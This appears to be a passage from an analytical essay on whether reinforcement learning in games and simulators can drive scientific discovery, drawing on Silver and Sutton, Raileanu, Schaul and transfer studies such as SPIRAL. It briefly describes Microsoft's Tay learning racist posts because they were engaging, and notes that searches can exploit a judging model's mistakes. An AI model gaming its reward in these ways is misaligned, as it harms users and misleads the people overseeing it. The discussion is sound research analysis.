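AlphaProof supports the argument for expecting the same success in science, because it applied AlphaZero's method to formal mathematics, using Lean to check proofs. AlphaFold does not support this argument, because it learned from measured protein structures. Optimists and doubters mostly disagree about whether scientific problems can have good enough checkers.

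The argument about abilities is:

1. Practice in games or simulators teaches general abilities, such as planning ahead and working through cases.
2. Scientists need those abilities.
3. So the practice makes a system better at science.

This argument can hold even where the one about findings fails. A pilot can learn to land a real plane in a crosswind by practicing in a flight simulator that shows a runway in the wrong place, but should not rely on the simulator to find the runway.

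### Rewards from the environment

The strongest case for the training method is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They concede that agents trained in games "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with a precise reward to open-ended problems without an obvious one. Language models then took over because human writing covers an enormous range of tasks. But Silver and Sutton argue that a model that imitates people has trouble going beyond what people know. They want to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself.

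Their proposal depends on grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action rather than from someone's opinion of it beforehand. A cake recipe gets a grounded reward when someone eats the cake and reports on the taste, but not when an expert scores the recipe after reading it. An agent that learns from results can do much better than the expert, but one that learns from the expert's scores can't, because an expert who fails to see the point of a new idea will score it badly.

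Silver and Sutton have a good answer to the complaint that science has no score like that of Go. The world is full of measurable quantities, such as yields, costs and exam results. They suggest that a neural network could choose which of these to reward based on the user's goal, and adjust the choice if the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a great deal of learning, but it would correct a bad choice only if people noticed the harm. Doctors who prescribed drugs for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, for example, were satisfied with the results until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

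"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives the example of an agent that looks for a stronger material. Its reward could combine measurements "from a materials simulator, such as tensile strength or Young's modulus" (a measure of stiffness). Such a reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular material, but it does depend on what the simulator's builders believed about materials in general.

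A simulation of a flawless solid can predict stiffness well, because stiffness depends mainly on the bonds between atoms, but it can greatly overestimate strength, which also depends on tiny cracks. A common rule of thumb puts the strength of a flawless solid at about a tenth of its Young's modulus. For glass, whose modulus is about 70 gigapascals, that gives 7 gigapascals, but ordinary window glass breaks at around 0.05. By the same rule, alumina, a ceramic, would be nearly twice as strong as steel, so an agent rewarded for strength in a simulator without cracks would choose alumina over steel. In reality, strong steels withstand several times as much tension as alumina.

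Silver and Sutton would probably reply that the agent should also learn from real experiments. Their essay describes a science agent that runs simulations and then suggests real experiments, and they want an agent to correct its model of the world as results come in. The agent would then use the simulator to select materials to test, and a laboratory would supply the final reward. A similar arrangement worked for the humanoid robot that learned to lift a box. But the agent could learn no faster than the laboratory could test materials. Silver and Sutton accept this, and suggest that the wait for real trials may act as a "natural brake" on AI that improves itself.

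### Could an agent discover that its simulator is wrong?

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to train agents in simulations. To show the limits of learning from human text, he has used the thought experiment of a language model trained on text by people who all believed that the Earth was flat. The model would reproduce their belief and, without contact with the world, would have no way to correct it. The 2025 essay similarly argues that a model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics.

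The same objection applies to a simulator whose builders believe that the Earth is flat. On the real Earth, whose radius R is about 6,371 kilometres, the curve of the sea hides roughly the lowest d²/2R of a ship at distance d from an observer whose eyes are at sea level. At 20 kilometres that is 31 metres, so the hull disappears before the mast. In the simulator, the sea hides nothing at any distance. Every voyage an agent made there, even over a million simulated years, would confirm that the Earth is flat, just as an agent in a Newtonian solar system would never find Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds. The agent might even be worse off than the language model, because old books may include sailors' reports that conflict with the accepted theory, whereas the simulator contains only what the theory implies.

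One reply to this objection is that an agent could learn how to investigate from simulated worlds even if none of them is accurate. Suppose it practises in thousands of such worlds, some flat and some round, and earns rewards for working out which kind it is in. It might learn to look for evidence that distinguishes them, such as ships disappearing hull first, and then do the same in the real world. The agent would still have to observe real ships, and the plan would depend on whether this ability transfers.

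### Variation, evaluation and the choice of problem

The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* summarises a more general account of discovery that Sutton has since given. He argues that discovery requires a system to produce different options, test them and keep the ones that work, a pattern he finds in evolution, the scientific method and reinforcement learning. Ordinary generative AI produces different options but does not test them, so it may fail to recognise a good new idea it has produced. He does not apply this criticism to language models that use proof checkers, run their own code or learn by reinforcement.

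The account explains well what AlphaGo and AlphaProof have in common, but it treats very different kinds of evaluation alike. The Decoder lists a checkmate, a valid proof and a high reward in a simulated environment as examples of clear goals. Unlike a checkmate, which ends the game, a high reward in a chemistry simulator may be weak evidence about real chemistry. Sutton also counts AlphaFold as capable of true discovery, but its prediction of a new structure remains untested until a laboratory measures that structure.

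Models' hypotheses may also vary too little. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models the text of about 100 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses that would extend the work. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ones by a standard measure of diversity, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. The measure does not assess quality, though, and competent scientists who read the same paper might also suggest similar next steps.

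DeepMind has had more success than most in applying AI to science, partly because it chooses problems carefully. Kohli, who leads its science programme, looks for "root node" problems, whose solution would make many others easier. He prefers those that scientists do not expect to solve by traditional methods within ten years. He also wants them to have, as protein folding did, a vast number of possible solutions, a measurable goal and plenty of data. In talks, Hassabis gives a similar list, but accepts an accurate and efficient simulator in place of the data.

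These criteria are sensible for a laboratory, but they make its record a poor guide to science as a whole. A surgeon who accepts only patients with good prospects will have a high success rate, but other patients can infer little from it about their own chances. Success also depends heavily on how accurate the simulator has to be. GNoME had an efficient simulator and a measurable goal, yet many of the crystals it predicted had an ordered arrangement of atoms that real ones would probably lack.

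The criteria may also influence what scientists study. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, and that AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% narrower range of topics. This narrowing is modest, and the comparison does not prove that AI caused it.

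Optimists can point to a forecast that came true. Early in 2026, Kohli wrote that it was only a matter of time before AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. By November, AI had proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Kohli also predicted that AI would enable dozens of breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize within five years. The success of the first forecast is limited evidence for the second, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be checked exactly, while most work that wins a science Nobel needs confirmation by measurement.

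### What makes games unusual

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that "games are a very, very unusual thing." One reason is that a game comes with a goal. The goal of a self-driving car is much harder to write down, because the car has to arrive promptly, obey the law and weigh risks to people's lives. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 to engage people on Twitter. Tay learned to post racist insults because they were very engaging, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

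In the same article, Noam Brown objected that most real strategic situations involve hidden information, whereas chess players can see the whole board. This objection is now somewhat weaker. Brown's own program, Libratus, had already beaten four professional poker players by learning from games against itself. The article described StarCraft II, a video game that hides most of the map, as still too hard for AI, but Silver and Sutton now count it among the games in which reinforcement learning has equalled or exceeded human performance.

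Poker is easier to simulate than medicine. A poker program has no access to its opponent's cards, but the simulator deals them from a standard deck, so every hand comes up as often in simulation as at a real table. To simulate patients, the builders would need to know how common each illness is, how often it causes each symptom and which illnesses doctors miss. Nobody knows all of this exactly. Hidden information is therefore a serious problem mainly when the simulator's builders lack it too.

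Quanta Magazine also reported a suggestion that AI might solve protein folding by turning it into a game. Since 2008, people had competed in an online game called Foldit to find plausible shapes for proteins, and a program might learn by trying to beat its own best score. Protein folding was an excellent problem to choose, but AlphaFold solved it without AlphaZero's approach. Domingos had doubted that this approach would carry over easily.

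### How fast the world gives answers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has its effects only when people turn new methods into products and adopt them widely, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons for such limits. A self-driving car has to drive in real traffic before its developers can learn from its failures, which takes time. People may also be unwilling to be test subjects while it learns.

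In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing". He notes that self-driving cars took decades. According to the magazine Prospect, he and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because systems that do well in development often fail in use. One example is software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospital patients.

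This argument is weaker when real experience can be collected in parallel. AlphaGo's training used about 30 million practice games. If that many people each played one two-hour game against it at the same time, it could collect all the games in an afternoon. But if a diabetes drug causes harm after five years, a trial will take five years to detect it, however many patients take part.

Much of the argument also concerns adoption, which is separate from discovery. A laboratory can discover a better battery years before anyone can buy one. For discovery, the relevant delay is the time needed to test an idea. Bisht and colleagues point out that a proof checker returns a result within seconds, a calculation of a crystal's stability takes hours, and an attempt to make the crystal can take months. They still recommend training AI scientists in simulators, which offer practice that published papers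 can't. Optimists and doubters therefore agree that real tests are slow, but disagree about how much a system can learn from each one. A system with extensive prior knowledge may need only a few tests.

### What counts as a good discovery

Roberta Raileanu, who leads a DeepMind team working on open-ended learning, thinks the hardest part is knowing what to reward. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk in which she contrasted science with AlphaGo's 37th move. The move was original, but the rules of Go already defined success. In science, deciding what would count as progress is a large part of the work.

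Raileanu's argument is about discoveries that later turn out to matter for another purpose. Someone in the 1800s who wanted to build a personal computer could not have done it by making a bigger abacus. The early electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, which inventors had developed to amplify radio signals. A program rewarded for faster calculation would have earned no reward for work on radio. Raileanu therefore wants systems to keep a varied collection of ideas and to reward novelty and interest as well as performance. For now, she uses a language model to judge what people would find interesting, so the search can exploit the model's mistakes.

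Raileanu also argued that research agents improve quickly at first and then stop, because they vary and combine known methods without making a conceptual leap. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 go far beyond small variations on known methods. But people had posed those problems, some more than a century earlier, so the results are not evidence against her point about choosing a goal.

That point applies only to some kinds of science. In others, people have already chosen clear goals, such as a room-temperature superconductor or a cheaper way to make a protein. Human scientists can't measure the value of an unfinished idea either. They rely on judgement, and a language model may be able to learn some of it from what scientists have written. Raileanu's team is also trying to train the ability to discover directly. Its program DiscoBench can generate more than 400 million AI research tasks,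 though each still comes with a score. Air Street Press reports that practice on more varied tasks has improved results on tasks the agent had not seen.

### Can a simulation add information?

Some doubters go further and repeat the old objection that a simulation can't reveal anything new. Information theory seems to support them. Let W be some fact about the world, X everything the builders knew when they wrote the simulator, and Y everything the simulator produces. If the simulator has no other contact with the world, the data processing inequality states that

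I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Here I(Y; W) is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about W. Suppose W is whether the atoms in a certain crystal are ordered, and the builders' knowledge leaves the chances at fifty-fifty. Then I(X; W) is zero, and even a billion simulations will not reduce the uncertainty.

This result is correct, but it describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could know. For such an observer, the Riemann hypothesis was never in doubt, because the axioms imply it. Mathematicians nevertheless spent 167 years without knowing whether it was true. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give AlphaZero as another example. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so by the usual measures everything the program learned contains hardly any information. Yet its network stores megabytes of useful knowledge about chess.

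They propose a measure for observers with limited computing power. Given some data X, consider every model P that can run within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

|P| is the length of the model in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to describe the data with the model's help. For the best model, Finzi and colleagues call |P| the epiplexity of the data, which is the structure that an observer can learn. The second term is what still looks random. One can estimate epiplexity roughly from a training run, since a model that keeps improving for a long time is absorbing a lot of structure.

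One test of the idea used simple simulators called cellular automata. Each is a row of 64 cells containing 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Language models learned to predict the row after 48 steps from the starting row.

| Rule | What the simulator does | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Shifts the pattern sideways and reverses its values at each step | Everything, almost at once |
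| 30 | Produces a row that looks random | Nothing |
| 54 | Produces complex but partly regular patterns | More and more as training continued |

All three rules are equally short, with eight entries each, but there was much for the models to learn only from rule 54. So computation can create learnable structure, and it is false that models can learn nothing new from a simulator.

What a model learns from the simulator may still be false of the world. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. A detailed simulation of a flat Earth could have high epiplexity. The data processing inequality also still applies to any fact that the builders' knowledge doesn't determine, such as which way people prefer to walk round a kitchen.

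Much of chemistry lies between these cases. Schrödinger's equation already implies a great deal about which crystals are stable, so chemists are often limited by computation rather than information. A better method of solving the equation could answer some of their questions without an experiment.

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, Schaul (2024) asks how far an agent could improve in a closed system, which receives nothing from outside. He argues that the agent could master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches what people want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough computing power. An observer outside the system judges the agent, but this judgement can't enter the system, so the agent has to learn from a stand-in, such as a reward function.

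Schaul's example was a system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It earns a point for each new theorem that Lean accepts and collects useful intermediate results until a proof is within reach. Two years later, AI proved the hypothesis in Lean, though not in a closed system. Schaul notes that the example avoids most of the difficulty with feedback, because Lean's verdicts match the observer's.

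Schaul writes that reinforcement learning can correct an agent's behaviour but not the feedback it receives, so an agent rewarded for finding crystals with low calculated energies could not discover that the calculation was wrong. His optimistic conclusion therefore depends on good feedback, which the doubters think science lacks.

### Do abilities learned in games transfer?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested the argument about abilities directly in *SPIRAL*. They trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was the result of the game. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight sets of exam questions, six of them in mathematics.

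A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, raised its average mathematics score from 34.0% to 44.5% without practising any mathematics. The researchers looked for habits that might explain this. In poker, for example, the model learned to compare the average results of its options. With the worst card, calling a bet loses two chips and folding loses one, so it should fold. Late in training, such calculations appeared in 78% of the games the researchers examined and in 28% of the mathematics solutions. Working through cases one by one carried over almost completely, appearing in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions.

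A model that other developers had already trained to reason gained much less, going from 60.4% to 61.8%. Games may therefore mostly help a raw model use abilities it already has, which ordinary training can also do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because practice against an opponent that moved at random did not help.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 29 families of games, most of them written by a language model. A small model first learned from records of a larger model playing against itself, which raised its average on 13 benchmarks from 45.5% to 62.5%. When it learned from the same records with the moves kept but the reasoning removed, the average fell to 28.8%, so the small model benefited from the larger one's reasoning and the moves alone didn't help. Self-play then added between 0.3 and 2.8 points across four models.

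One of the four models scored 5.8 points higher when trained on the larger model's solutions to ordinary logic and mathematics problems than when trained on the larger model's games. *GameSmith* also improved factual knowledge less than logical reasoning, as expected, since a card game contains no facts about chemistry.

Other studies also find that transfer depends on how the model trains. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model learned from the results of a search through possible moves. Its win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score in mathematics rose from 24.1 to 36.6. Longer reasoning alone did not help. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that the result of a game doesn't show whether the model used general reasoning or a trick that works only in that game. It therefore gives extra reward for reasoning that seems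 likely to apply elsewhere.

In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on problems much closer to science. Their program built random arrangements of blocks, pulleys and other objects in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and turned the results into questions, such as how fast a certain block is moving after three seconds. The model earned a reward if its answer was within 5% of the simulator's.

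The researchers removed questions that a model could answer correctly for the wrong reason. If a block slides on a movable wedge, for example, a model might treat the two as one solid object and still get the right number. The program simulated simplified versions of each scene and discarded the question if any of them gave the same answer. With this filter, a small model's score on 77 mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad rose from 5.7% to 13.2%, compared with only 7.1% without it.

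| Practice | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three games | Qwen3-4B-Base | Eight benchmarks | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Three games | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, already trained to reason | Eight benchmarks | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 29 families of games, after learning from a larger model | Qwen3-8B-Base | 13 benchmarks | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Simulated mechanics | Qwen2.5-32B | Physics Olympiad | 19.8% | 25.2% |
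| Simulated mechanics | Qwen3-30B | Physics Olympiad | 35.6% | 40.0% |

A gain of 5.4 points on 77 problems is about four more correct answers, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But all five models improved on the Olympiad problems. One of them also learned to solve a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, a situation the researchers' program could not have set up. It failed all eight attempts before training and succeeded in four of eight afterwards. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to imitate MuJoCo.

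The Olympiad problems are close to being defined by rules. They state their idealisations, such as a string without mass or a surface without friction, and the correct answer is whatever follows from those and the laws of mechanics. Examiners do not check it by experiment. If a problem asked how fast Mercury's orbit turns according to Newton's laws, the correct answer would leave out the 43 arcseconds per century that those laws fail to explain. Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the results as transfer from simulation to the real world, but the tests took place on paper. The researchers also warn that simulators may encode assumptions that do not hold in reality.

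Most of the tests in *SPIRAL* are mathematics problems, which are fully defined by rules. The main exceptions are GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and parts of MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. Many of their answers depend on facts about the world. After training on games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved on GPQA-Diamond from 30.6% to 40.1%, though the first score was measured with worked examples in the prompt. It learned no science from the games, so it presumably reasoned better with facts it already knew. Better reasoning would help a scientist, but experts already knew the answers to the test questions. Researchers could test whether game practice helps with discovery by giving the same number of laboratory experiments to two copies of a model, one with the practice and one without, and comparing what they find.
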